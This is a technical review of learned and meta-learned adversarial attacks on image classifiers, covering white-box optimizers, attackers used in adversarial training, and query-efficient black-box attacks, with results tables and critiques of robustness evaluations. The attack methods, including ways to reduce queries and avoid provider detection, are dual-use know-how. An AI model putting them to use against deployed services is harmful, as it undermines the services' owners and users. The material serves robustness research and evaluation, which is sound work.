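The budget can block the gradients that train the network, a problem ordinary learned optimizers do not have. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of up to 2/255, four full steps in one direction take a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range. If the next step also points outward, the projection cancels it and, as with a generator's clipped output, no gradient passes back. Later losses then provide no training signal for that step or, along this path, for the ones before it. Over 20 steps, this can happen at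 a large share of the pixels.

Yang and colleagues addressed this with a straight-through estimator. The attack still clips the pixel, but backpropagation ignores the clipping and passes the gradient on unchanged. For a pixel at +7/255 whose update would take it to +9/255, the true derivative is 0, but the estimator uses 1. The estimator's value is wrong for very small changes in the network's output but useful for larger ones. If the loss would be higher with the pixel further inside the budget, the network learns to reduce its output, and after enough training the pixel moves inward.

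### Basic Meta-Attack on the defense it was trained on

Even with this correction, Yang and colleagues found training unstable, so they added a penalty for departing from PGD. Their Basic Meta-Attack maximizes

E[ Σₜ ( wₜ · L(f(x′ₜ), y) − λ ‖gₜ − sign(∇ₜ)‖² ) ]

with λ = 0.1. In the one-pixel example, the squared difference from PGD is 0.13 at the first step, where both rules move up, and 1.39 at the second, where only PGD turns around. The penalty thus falls mainly on steps where the memory overrules the current gradient. In a test on one defense, every positive λ gave faster training and a stronger attack than λ = 0, while the choice among positive values made little difference to the final strength. The penalty also keeps the learned rule close to PGD, which may limit how much it can gain.

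The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory to keep or overwrite at each step. It has two layers of 20 units, with about 5,000 weights in total. Like Xiong and Hsieh's network, it handles each pixel value separately.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate optimizer for each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, then used it to attack that classifier. All the attacks took 20 steps of size 2/255 and maximized the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack, in percent. HYDRA also prunes its network, and FastAT trains on one-step attacks.

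| Defense | PGD | PGD with momentum | Adam | Convolutional network | Basic Meta-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73 | 59.27 | 58.69 | 59.42 | 58.57 |
| Pre-training | 56.77 | 57.12 | 56.77 | 57.40 | 56.63 |
| Overfitting | 54.27 | 54.67 | 54.30 | 54.95 | 54.13 |
| FastAT | 46.69 | 47.33 | 46.69 | 47.58 | 46.54 |

Basic Meta-Attack was the strongest attack on every defense, but it beat PGD by only 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points, or about 15 of the 10,000 test images. The difference is probably not due to chance, because four repeat runs on each defense differed by at most 0.02 points. The advantage was similar when Yang and colleagues instead limited the total length of the perturbation, ‖x′ − x‖₂, at 0.16 points on one classifier and 0.25 on another.

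A trained update rule is not necessarily better than PGD. The convolutional network in the table also received the gradient at every step and returned a direction, but it was weaker than PGD on all four defenses. It has no memory and processes the whole image instead of single values, so the comparison can't show which difference weakened it.

Yang and colleagues drew training data from the CIFAR-10 test set, but the optimizers do not seem to have simply memorized the images. An optimizer trained on 1,000 of those images was about as effective on the full test set as one trained on all 10,000. An evaluator may also train on the images under attack, as long as the training counts toward the attack's total computation. The comparison with PGD matched the number of attack steps but did not count the training, which an evaluator who uses Basic Meta-Attack has to repeat for every new defense.

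### Running the attack for longer than in training

Both recurrent optimizers still worked when run for more steps than they were trained on. Basic Meta-Attack, trained with 20 steps, outperformed the hand-designed optimizers on all four defenses at attack lengths from 1 to 100 steps.

Xiong and Hsieh trained their optimizer with ten steps and then also ran it for 40. Much of its advantage over PGD is speed. On a VGG-16 classifier with ordinary adversarial training, ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 42.32%, and ten steps of the learned optimizer reduced it to 41.07%. PGD reached 40.75% in 100 steps, while the learned optimizer reached 40.70% in 40. On all five defended classifiers they tested, 40 learned steps matched or beat 100 steps of PGD, but never by more than 0.14 percentage points.

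The learned rule was clearly better than PGD over ten steps, but PGD nearly caught up when it ran for longer. This is consistent with the recorded losses, which show the learned attack's lead was largest in the first few steps, and with a training objective that rewards early gains. The number of steps may also partly explain why Xiong and Hsieh reported an improvement of more than a point and Yang and colleagues reported 0.15, since Yang and colleagues gave both attacks 20 steps, although the classifiers and losses also differed.

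This optimizer was trained alongside only one of the five classifiers. All five used the same architecture and images, so the result is little evidence of how well the optimizer would work against other kinds of defenses. Yang and colleagues addressed that problem with a separate training method designed for unseen defenses.

### Training the classifier and the attacker together

Speed matters most in adversarial training, where the defender must attack every training image repeatedly. Xiong and Hsieh first tested whether training against a better attack would produce a more robust classifier. On MNIST, they gave PGD a line search, which starts each step with a large step size and halves it until the loss rises enough. An adversarially trained classifier had 87.33% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 86.09% under the improved attack. A classifier trained against the improved attack did better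 under ordinary PGD, with 88.71% accuracy.

A line search evaluates the classifier again for every step size it tries, so using one throughout training takes a lot of computation. A learned optimizer adjusts its steps with only a little extra arithmetic per pixel. Joint training alternates between updating the attacker's weights φ and the classifier's weights θ. For each batch, the current attacker perturbs the images, then training updates φ to increase the loss and θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The attacker only has to work against the current classifier on the training images.

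Such a game may not converge. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function xy, where one player chooses x to minimize it and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y because x is positive, the first then lowers x because y is positive, and with small steps they circle the solution without approaching it. In adversarial training, the classifier may similarly keep adapting to the latest attacker without becoming robust to others.

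Jiang and colleagues' framework, L2L (for "learning to learn"), used a convolutional attacker that processes the whole image. They tried three versions on a wide residual network, a large image classifier. The naive attacker received only the image, as an ordinary generator does. The gradient attacker received the image and the loss gradient and produced a perturbation in one pass. The two-step attacker applied the same network twice and computed a new gradient in between. They stopped at two steps because unrolling more would have required too much computation.

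A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against the naive attacker had 94.53% accuracy on clean images but only 0.01% under 20 steps of PGD. The naive attacker receives no gradient, so it gets no direct information about how the classifier has just changed, and Jiang and colleagues found its training very unstable. Presumably the classifier learned to resist little beyond this attacker's perturbations.

The other two versions appeared to beat ordinary adversarial training. Under 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 51.17% with the gradient attacker and 54.32% with the two-step attacker, compared with 47.04% for the published classifier that Jiang and colleagues used as their baseline. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because they trained the baseline themselves. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 29.75% with the two-step attacker and 22.06% for the baseline, although clean accuracy was lower with the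 two-step attacker, at 60.95% compared with 62.68%.

Training was also faster with L2L, because it computes one or two gradients per image instead of ten. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 1,311 seconds with ten-step PGD, 618 with the gradient attacker and 805 with the two-step attacker. The classifier trained alongside the gradient attacker had 49.68% accuracy under that attacker, between its accuracy under 20 and 100 steps of PGD.

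Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), by contrast, made the attacker more elaborate in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. Their method, L2LDA, applies a convolutional generator repeatedly, ten times in the released settings. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the generator receives random noise as well as the image and its gradient, and an additional loss encourages different perturbations for different noise. The aim was to expose the classifier to a range of attacks on each image so that it could not adapt to a single one.

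Xiong and Hsieh used their 120-weight optimizer in the same kind of joint training, with ten steps per attack, and called the result RNN-Adv. They also applied it to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across their white-box attacks, and the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data.

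| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Seconds per pass, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with PGD | 94.28 | 40.75 | 45.13 | 122 |
| L2LDA | 93.16 | 34.27 | 44.19 | 1,972 |
| RNN-Adv | 95.51 | 42.89 | 45.98 | 269 |
| TRADES | 95.50 | 45.95 | 52.68 | 189 |
| RNN-TRADES | 95.80 | 47.23 | 54.11 | 444 |

The learned optimizer improved both kinds of training on every classifier, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. L2LDA, whose generator has 500,944 weights, did worse than ordinary adversarial training in all three columns and took 16 times as long. Diversity may still help, but in this form it did not outweigh the difficulty of training such a large attacker.

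RNN-Adv takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary adversarial training, because it still computes ten gradients per image and then backpropagates through the unrolled attack. This weakens the comparison between them, because a defender could have used the same time to train against PGD with more steps or a line search. Xiong and Hsieh's MNIST experiment suggests that this would also have helped. Without a comparison to that kind of training, it isn't clear that learning the update rule was the best use of the extra computation.

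In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to output a mean and a spread for the change to each pixel value, and trained the classifier on perturbations drawn at random from that distribution. A bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, helps keep it from shrinking to a single perturbation. The generator receives the image and two gradients, one at the clean image and one after a one-step attack.

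They also fitted a distribution to each image separately, without a generator. On CIFAR-100, 27.13% of images were still classified correctly under all their white-box attacks after training with separately fitted distributions, compared with 26.87% after training with the generator and 24.49% after ordinary adversarial training. Training with the generator was nearly twice as fast as ordinary adversarial training, while separate fitting was nearly five times slower. Here the amortization gap was about a quarter of a percentage point, and the generator used roughly a tenth of the computation of separate fitting.

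### Tests and retests of the jointly trained classifiers

A classifier's accuracy against the attacker it trained with is weak evidence of robustness, so these defenses need to be tested against other attacks. Jiang and colleagues used PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which works on the margin between logits, and transfer from surrogate models. They also tried 100,000 random perturbations of each test image, and accuracy stayed above 82%. This was a careful evaluation for its time, but two of their own results suggest it was not enough.

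The classifier trained with a "slim" version of the gradient attacker, which takes less compute, kept 53.02% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 42.72% under CW. With the main version, CW was the weaker attack, and the classifier kept 53.5% accuracy under it. It is hard to see why changing the training attacker should reverse the order of the two test attacks so sharply. Based on the PGD results alone, the slim version would seem more robust than the main one.

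The other combines L2L with adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs each image's internal features relative to those of a second image and softens the label. Jiang and colleagues report 79.20% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 73.46% under CW. These figures are almost certainly far too high, since the most robust model on the main RobustBench leaderboard in 2026 keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein tested a classifier from the inventors of interpolation training, its accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Its accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy loss was 71.40%, so that attack alone would not have revealed the problem.

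Dong and colleagues had no access to L2L's code and could not reproduce its published results from the training settings in the paper. They then retrained it with their own settings and generator, and it reached 48.55% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 47.14% under 100. The second figure is close to the 47.72% that Jiang and colleagues report for the gradient attacker, but five points below Jiang and colleagues' two-step result. In the same comparison, Dong and colleagues' own method kept a little over 51% under 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues later released the L2L code, along with scripts for PGD and CW attacks, with the published version, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2021).

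L2LDA is the only one of the three learned-attack defenses with a clear retest under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's retest lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy modestly, from the reported 37.40% to 34.95%. On MNIST, its accuracy dropped from 94.61% to 87.99%, slightly below the 88.50% of Mądry and colleagues' classifier. Square Attack caused nearly all of the MNIST drop, while the three gradient-based attacks left accuracy at 93.56% or higher. The original figures may also have been somewhat high because Jang and colleagues chose when to stop training by looking at test performance, as they note in their code.

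Xiong and Hsieh tested RNN-Adv with PGD, CW, the L2LDA attacker, their own optimizer and transferred examples. The transferred examples lowered accuracy much less than the white-box attacks did, as expected if the gradients are sound. Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for RNN-Adv. AutoAttack typically lowered the reported accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by two to five points, and RNN-Adv would probably lose a similar amount. The PGD-trained classifiers it was compared with would also lose some accuracy, so RNN-Adv might stay ahead, but its lead on the Wide ResNet is only 0.85 points.

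## Learned search when the attacker sees only the model's outputs

A learned optimizer needs the target's gradient at every step, but an attacker who can only submit images has to learn about the target one query at a time.

### What a query reveals

Each query returns the model's score for every class in a score-based attack, but only the winning label in a decision-based attack. Suppose the attacker can read the score s of the two-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, which is 0.4 for the image (0.50, 0.40). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives 0.44, and raising the second instead gives 0.34. From these three queries, the attacker can calculate the slopes, 4 and −6, and therefore the direction in which PGD would step. A decision-based attacker who made the same queries would get the label "cat" each time and couldn't calculate the slopes from them.

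Measuring the slopes one by one takes a very large number of queries for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual method makes two queries for each, one on either side of the current value, so a single gradient takes 6,144 queries. For the larger images of Tiny ImageNet, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) put the number at more than 20,000 in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*.

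Attackers need to limit their queries partly because companies that offer a model over the internet typically charge for each one, as Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. A long series of nearly identical images is also easy to detect. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) suggests that a provider could refuse sequences of inputs that all lie within ε of each other, which would stop most score-based attacks, including the paper's own. The attacker's own computation is less restricted, so it makes sense to use it for training if that saves queries.

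### Random search with squares

Square Attack, the member of AutoAttack that neither computes nor estimates gradients, first covers the image with colored stripes and then proposes one square per query. It picks the square's position at random and shifts all the pixels inside by +ε or −ε in each of the three color channels, which gives eight possible combinations. It keeps the square only if the loss rises.

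Large squares can raise the loss quickly at first, but later they tend to overwrite changes that were already working. Square Attack therefore shrinks the squares on a hand-written schedule. By default, the first square covers 30% of the image, and the area halves after 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the squares start about 18 pixels wide and end as single pixels. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein used a schedule that starts at 80% of the image and shrinks the squares more slowly.

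Both schedules treat every image and every model alike. If large squares are still working well on some image after 500 queries, the attack shrinks them anyway.

### Two small controllers

Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with a trained network, and called the result Meta Square Attack. The size controller has two hidden layers of ten units, or about 150 weights. One of its two inputs is the time elapsed, log₂(t/T + 1), where t is the number of queries so far and T is 5,000. The other is a running measure R of recent success, which the attack updates after each query:

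R ← γR + (1 − γ) · r / 0.25

Here r is 1 if the last square raised the loss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. R stays near 1 when a quarter of the proposals succeed. With γ = 0.9, a success moves R from 1 to 1.3 and a failure moves it to 0.9. The controller outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the attack converts to a width between one pixel and the whole image.

The color controller is a second network of the same shape. It receives the time elapsed and the recent success rate of one color, and returns a score for that color. The attack runs it for all eight colors and turns the scores into probabilities, keeping each above a minimum so that no color disappears from the search.

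Training these controllers by unrolling the attack, as Xiong and Hsieh did with their ten-step optimizer, would be hopeless. The attack may run for thousands of steps, each with a random draw and an all-or-nothing decision to keep or discard the square. The gradient would be extremely noisy and would probably vanish or explode. Yatsura and colleagues used a greedy gradient instead:

g = (1/T) Σₜ ∇_φ L( f(Π(x′ₜ + δₜ₊₁)), y ),  with x′ₜ held constant

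In this formula, δₜ₊₁ is the proposed square and φ denotes the controllers' weights. The current image x′ₜ also depends on φ through all the earlier squares, but training ignores this dependence. It treats each step separately and teaches the controllers to propose a square that raises the loss immediately. This is like backpropagation truncated after one step, so it has the most extreme short-horizon bias.

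Another flaw is that the formula, taken literally, counts proposals that the attack would discard. Suppose large squares raise the loss by 1.0 one time in ten and lower it by 0.2 otherwise, while small squares always raise it by 0.01. The attack keeps only improvements, so it would gain an average of 0.1 per query from large squares and 0.01 from small ones. But the formula would favor small squares, because it averages over all proposals and gives −0.08 for large ones. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy gradient is biased toward immediate gains but found it worked reasonably well.

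Training still requires white-box access to some model, because the formula contains the gradient of f. It also requires smooth versions of two discrete choices, the width in whole pixels and the color. An attack with the trained controllers requires neither white-box access nor the smooth versions.

### Results on sixteen other models

Yatsura and colleagues trained the controllers on one small adversarially trained network, a ResNet-18, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 queries per attack. They then attacked 16 other CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 1,000 different images. The table gives the reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the better of the two fixed schedules for each model at the same number of queries.

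| Queries | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

On all 16 models, Meta Square Attack after 500 queries either beat the better fixed schedule after 1,000 queries or came within 0.8 points of it. The controllers thus roughly halved the number of queries needed to reach that level.

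By 5,000 queries, the advantage had almost disappeared. Xiong and Hsieh found something similar with gradients, where PGD nearly caught up with the learned optimizer when PGD ran for longer. The decline may also come partly from training, in which the controllers never ran past 1,000 queries. The original Square Attack's fixed schedule also helps it here, because the schedule stretches to fit the total number of queries, which the attacker must choose beforehand.

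The size controller helps early in the attack, and the color controller helps later. On one of the most robust models in the set, accuracy after 500 queries was 80.0% with the better fixed schedule and 76.9% with the size controller alone, and adding the color controller changed nothing. After 5,000 queries, accuracy was 67.6% with the size controller alone and 67.5% with the original schedule, and adding the color controller to either lowered it to 67.2%.

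The size controller shrinks the squares over time, as the hand-written schedules do, but more slowly when proposals often succeed. The color controller drew black and white about 18% of the time each, instead of 12.5%, on the one model for which Yatsura and colleagues show its choices.

These 16 models differ only moderately from the source model. Their architectures and training procedures are different, but all are robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and most use some form of adversarial training, as the source did. The results provide little evidence about defenses that work on a different principle.

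### Why the controllers transfer to other datasets

Neither controller receives the image, the label or the model's scores. The elapsed time and the success rate mean the same thing for a ten-class problem and a thousand-class problem, and the output is relative to the image's size. An output of 0.3, for example, gives a square 10 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image and 67 pixels wide on a 224-pixel one. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 would have learned patterns that suit ten particular classes, and many designs could not accept the larger image without changes or resizing.

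The controllers trained on CIFAR-10 beat the better fixed schedule on two CIFAR-100 models by 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries, but by only 0.1 and 0.4 at 5,000. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, they beat it by about two points at 500 queries, and by 1.2 and 2.3 at 5,000. The ImageNet gains are less certain because the standard errors were around one point.

The largest differences were in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models. After 2,500 queries to a VGG-16 network, the attack had still failed on 51.5% of images with the original schedule and 16.5% with the controllers. But the original schedule started with squares covering only 1% of the image and may have been a poor choice for the task. Yatsura and colleagues say that the size of the gain depends on how well the fixed schedule suits each problem.

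General inputs were not enough for the size controller to transfer to a different perturbation limit. Yatsura and colleagues also tested an attack that limits the total length ‖x′ − x‖₂ instead of the largest change to any value. With colors drawn uniformly, the original size controller did slightly worse than AutoAttack's schedule on all five models at 1,000 queries and above. Its inputs meant the same as before, but a square of a given size now had a different effect. A size controller retrained for the new limit, combined with the old color controller, beat both fixed schedules.

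### Learning to use noisy gradient estimates

Other black-box attacks keep the loop of gradient descent and try to estimate the gradient from fewer queries. Such methods are called zeroth-order, since they use only a function's values. A common estimate queries the model at q random points near the current image:

ĝ = (1/μq) Σᵢ [ F(x′ + μuᵢ) − F(x′) ] uᵢ

F is the attack loss, uᵢ is a random direction and μ is a small distance. The estimate leans toward directions that raise the loss and away from those that lower it. With 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.13, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

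In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019) trained two recurrent networks to make better use of such estimates. Both have ten hidden units and handle each pixel value separately, like the white-box optimizers. The first takes the noisy estimate and returns the change to the pixel. Its memory lets it average over many steps, so its updates are much smoother than the estimates.

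The second network sets how much each pixel varies in the next set of random directions. If the recent estimates or updates for a pixel were large, it raises the variance there, so the attack focuses more of its queries on pixels that seem to matter. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy but biases it toward pixels that already looked important, so the attack uses ordinary random directions at about half of its steps. In an MNIST test, the second network brought the estimates closer to the true gradient, and the improvement grew with the number of directions.

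The learned optimizer reached a lower loss, and did so faster, than three tuned hand-designed methods that used the same number of directions per step. Ruan and colleagues mainly report loss curves, which makes it hard to compare the number of queries their attack needs with the number other attacks need. Each CIFAR-10 step uses 51 queries, one at the current image and one for each of 50 random directions, so 200 steps would use 10,200.

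Ruan and colleagues also trained the optimizer on the same classifier it later attacked, with 100 images for training and 100 others for testing. They normally assumed that the attacker has gradients during training. Without them, the attacker would have to measure the slope for every pixel at every step, which would take about 1.2 million queries for one 200-step training attack on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, an optimizer trained on MNIST did about as well on CIFAR-10 as one trained on CIFAR-10 from the start. However, transfer failed easily when the size of the gradients changed, and Ruan and colleagues had to rescale the updates for a completely different task.

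### Predicting the gradient or the outputs

Du and colleagues trained a network to predict the gradient directly from the image. A different target has different gradients, so the network has to adapt during the attack. They prepared it for this with Reptile, a meta-training method. At each round, a copy of the network takes a small training step on each of several known classifiers, which gives weights θ′₁ to θ′ₙ, and the shared weights then move toward their average:

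θ ← θ + η · (1/n) Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θ)

Repeating this gives a starting point from which a few updates should be enough to adapt the network to a new classifier. In the CIFAR-10 attack, the network's gradient predictions guide most steps without any queries to measure gradients. At every fifth step, the attack uses 1,000 queries to measure the gradient for the 500 pixel values where the last prediction was largest, then fine-tunes the network on these measurements.

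The method, called Meta Attack, needed an average of 1,583 queries against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that it had not been trained on. AutoZOOM, the most efficient fixed attack in the comparison, needed 3,112. But Meta Attack succeeded on 94% of images and AutoZOOM on all of them, so Meta Attack's average may be lower partly because it gave up on the hardest images. The gap in success rates was wider in targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Against a VGG-19 network, Meta Attack used 11,498 queries and succeeded on 54% of images, while AutoZOOM used 53,778 and succeeded on 87%.

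Much of the performance came from fine-tuning during the attack. Compared with starting the same network from random weights, meta-training saved about 30% of the queries and raised the success rate by 7%. In an MNIST test, the meta-trained network averaged 1,103 queries, the randomly initialized one 1,721, and one trained on a single classifier 1,899. The randomly initialized network failed on about 9% of images, so its average isn't quite comparable, but training on one classifier clearly brought little benefit. Meta Square Attack did well with a single source model, probably because its controllers learn when to shrink a square, whereas this network must learn gradients that differ from model to model.

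*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) criticizes Meta Attack for training on natural images instead of the altered images that occur during an attack. It also argues that such a small network cannot predict the gradient of a large image well. Later results support the second point. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), Meta Attack succeeded on 17.5% of images with an average of 8,341 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 1,112.

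Ma and colleagues trained a network, the Simulator, to predict the target's logits, which are far fewer than the image's pixels. For training data, they ran Bandits, a fixed attack that estimates gradients from pairs of queries, against several classifiers and recorded every query and answer. For each recording, a copy of the Simulator trains on the first t query pairs and then predicts the answers to the rest. The prediction error determines how the Simulator's initial weights change, so the network trains on the same task it performs in an attack.

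Simulator Attack sends the first t query pairs to the real target and fine-tunes the Simulator on the outputs. It then sends only every m-th pair to the target and uses the Simulator for the rest. With t = 10 and m = 5, an attack of 110 steps would use 30 real pairs, or 60 queries instead of 220. The regular queries to the target also keep the Simulator accurate as the image changes, which Ma and colleagues found crucial for difficult targeted attacks.

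Ma and colleagues report success rates similar to the best attacks of the time, with several orders of magnitude fewer queries. A reduction that large over Bandits itself seems unlikely. Even a perfect Simulator would only reproduce the steps that Bandits would have taken, so sending one query pair in m to the target should reduce queries by at most a factor of about m.

### Search as a reinforcement learning problem

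Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a network that selects actions, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. A black-box attack can calculate the reward from the target's outputs, so neither training nor attacking requires gradients from the target. Recent attacks differ in whether the agent keeps what it learned on one image when it attacks the next.

Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent in their attack, RLAB, on 80% of the validation images and tested it on the rest. RLAB divides the image into small patches and measures how adding or removing noise in each patch affects the probability of the correct class. The agent then chooses how many patches to change. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they report a 100% success rate with an average of 178 queries, against 401 for Square Attack. However, a 224-pixel image has 12,544 patches of the size they used, so 178 queries would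 not be enough to test each patch once. They apparently did not count these tests, which they describe as fast parallel operations on a graphics card, but a company that charges per image would charge for each one.

Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, trains a new agent for each image. They argue that training an agent in advance departs from the usual goal of black-box attacks, which is to find each perturbation independently with as few queries as possible. This objection is fair when training queries the target, but Meta Square Attack was trained without querying the target.

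RIBA's agent has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor stores a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation and draws candidates from that distribution. The critic is a network with six hidden units that learns to predict the reward, which is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. After each query, the attack updates the critic 40 times on stored results and the actor 120 times on the critic's predictions, without further queries. The table compares the number of queries in successful attacks on undefended models.

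| Target | RIBA, mean | Square Attack, mean | RIBA, median | Square Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 147 | 50 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 239 | 221 | 66 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 311 | 204 | 79 | 102 |

RIBA was clearly better only on the ResNet-18, the model on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. On the ViT, it had the lower median, but its mean was about 50% higher. On Inception-v3, Square Attack was faster for most images, while RIBA was faster on the hardest 5%, with a mean of 2,069 queries against 2,779. Since RIBA starts afresh for each attack, these results are not evidence for or against training on earlier attacks.

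The agent in Zhou, He and colleagues' *RLGPA* (2026) does keep its policy across images. The attack is decision-based and aims to change as few pixel values as possible, with no limit on how much each one changes. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, then restores groups of values to their originals. It keeps each restoration if the label stays wrong and undoes it otherwise. Each of the agent's seven actions combines a rule for choosing groups with a group size. As in Meta Square Attack, the agent's inputs describe the progress of the search but not the image. They include the share of values still altered, the queries left and the recent success of each action.

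In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RLGPA altered a median of 0.85% of an image's 3,072 values (about 26) after 2,000 queries, while SparseEvo, a fixed attack, altered 1.81%. After 1,000 queries, however, SparseEvo did much better, altering 2.10% compared with RLGPA's 8.69%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the agent's learning carried over to new images. They let it attack some images, froze its weights and then ran it on 20 others. The median number of altered values was 165 with no earlier experience, 23 after 40 images and 21.5 after 120. In another test on 100 images, an agent that kept both its weights and its stored experience between images had a median of 24.5, while one that started again for each image had a median of 122.5.

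The agent evidently learned a useful policy, but a person could have written one about as good. An attack that always used the same action, which first tries the groups whose values have been in the fewest failed restorations, reached a median of 25.5, and a fixed schedule of actions reached 30.5. Neither was significantly worse than the trained agent in the paired tests. The agent also learned on the classifier it was attacking, so these results don't show whether its policy would work on an unseen defense.

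## Training an attack to work on defenses it has not seen

RLGPA's agent and Basic Meta-Attack's optimizers were trained on the classifiers they attacked. An evaluator would rather train an attack once, freeze it and apply it to each new defense. How well this works depends on what is new about the defense.

### Degrees of novelty

An attack problem can differ from the training problems in at least six respects.

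| What is new | What changes for the attack |
|---|---|
| Images | The starting points, while the classifier stays the same |
| More steps | The late part of the attack, which training never reached |
| Weights | The details of the gradients, because the same network started training from other random values |
| Architecture | Often the typical size of the gradients too, and how quickly they change from step to step |
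| Dataset | The number of classes, often the number of pixels, and sometimes the budget |
| Kind of defense | Possibly whether the gradients lead to adversarial examples at all |

Basic Meta-Attack worked well on new images and with more steps. The order of the table is only rough, though. Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimizer still worked with an additional layer but not with a new activation function, and both are changes of architecture. A trained attack may also work better against an adversarially trained classifier for another dataset than against a defense for the same dataset that relies on randomness.

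### Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack

Yang and colleagues designed Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) to work on unseen defenses. It uses the same small LSTM as Basic Meta-Attack, but trains it on four defenses. Each training round uses three of them, chosen at random, and holds out the fourth to simulate an unseen defense.

Let J_train(φ) be Basic Meta-Attack's objective, the summed attack loss minus the penalty for departing from PGD, averaged over the three chosen defenses. J_test is the same objective on the held-out one. The round begins with a trial step that raises J_train:

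φ′ = φ + β ∇J_train(φ)

The optimizer then attacks the held-out defense with the trial weights φ′, and training adjusts the original weights φ to increase

J_train(φ) + μ J_test(φ′)

The next round draws a new split. Yang and colleagues set β = 0.0001 and μ = 1.

Since φ′ depends on φ, the chain rule gives this gradient for the adjustment:

∇J_train(φ) + μ (I + β ∇²J_train(φ)) ∇J_test(φ′)

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇²J_train is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope of J_train changes as each weight changes. With about 5,000 weights, this matrix has some 25 million entries, but software can multiply it by a vector without constructing the full matrix.

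An optimizer with one weight, φ, illustrates the effect of the second derivatives. Let J_train have a slope of 2 and a second derivative of −4 at φ, let J_test have a slope of 3 at φ′, and let β = 0.1. The formula gives 2 + (1 − 0.4) × 3 = 3.8, whereas adding the two slopes would give 5. The formula gives a smaller value because raising φ flattens J_train, which shortens a trial step that was helping on the held-out defense.

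When β is small, the objective is approximately

J_train(φ) + μ J_test(φ) + μβ ∇J_train(φ) · ∇J_test(φ)

The last term is large when the two gradients point the same way, so it favors weights at which a change that helps on three defenses also helps on the fourth. Without this term, and with μ = 1, the objective would on average count all four defenses equally, as ordinary joint training does. The difference between MAMA and ordinary joint training is therefore proportional to β. At β = 0.0001, the factor of 0.6 in the one-weight example would be 0.9996. An unrolled recurrent network can have second derivatives far larger than −4 in magnitude, so the term may still matter, but a large effect would be surprising.

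### Four held-out defenses

Yang and colleagues trained on sets of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked four others. They compared MAMA with two simpler methods. One trains a separate optimizer on each training defense and reports the best one. The other trains a single optimizer on all four. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent when the training set was TRADES, AWP, Unlabeled and SAT, all forms of adversarial training. BoT is adversarial training with carefully tuned settings, and PGD-AT is the standard form. The last two columns come from the separate experiment with Basic Meta-Attack, which covered only two of these defenses.

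| Held-out defense | Best single optimizer | Joint training | MAMA | PGD | Optimizer trained on this defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 56.84 | 56.81 | 56.74 | 56.77 | 56.63 |
| BoT | 56.02 | 55.98 | 55.94 | – | – |
| PGD-AT | 50.82 | 50.80 | 50.74 | – | – |
| FastAT | 46.78 | 46.75 | 46.69 | 46.69 | 46.54 |

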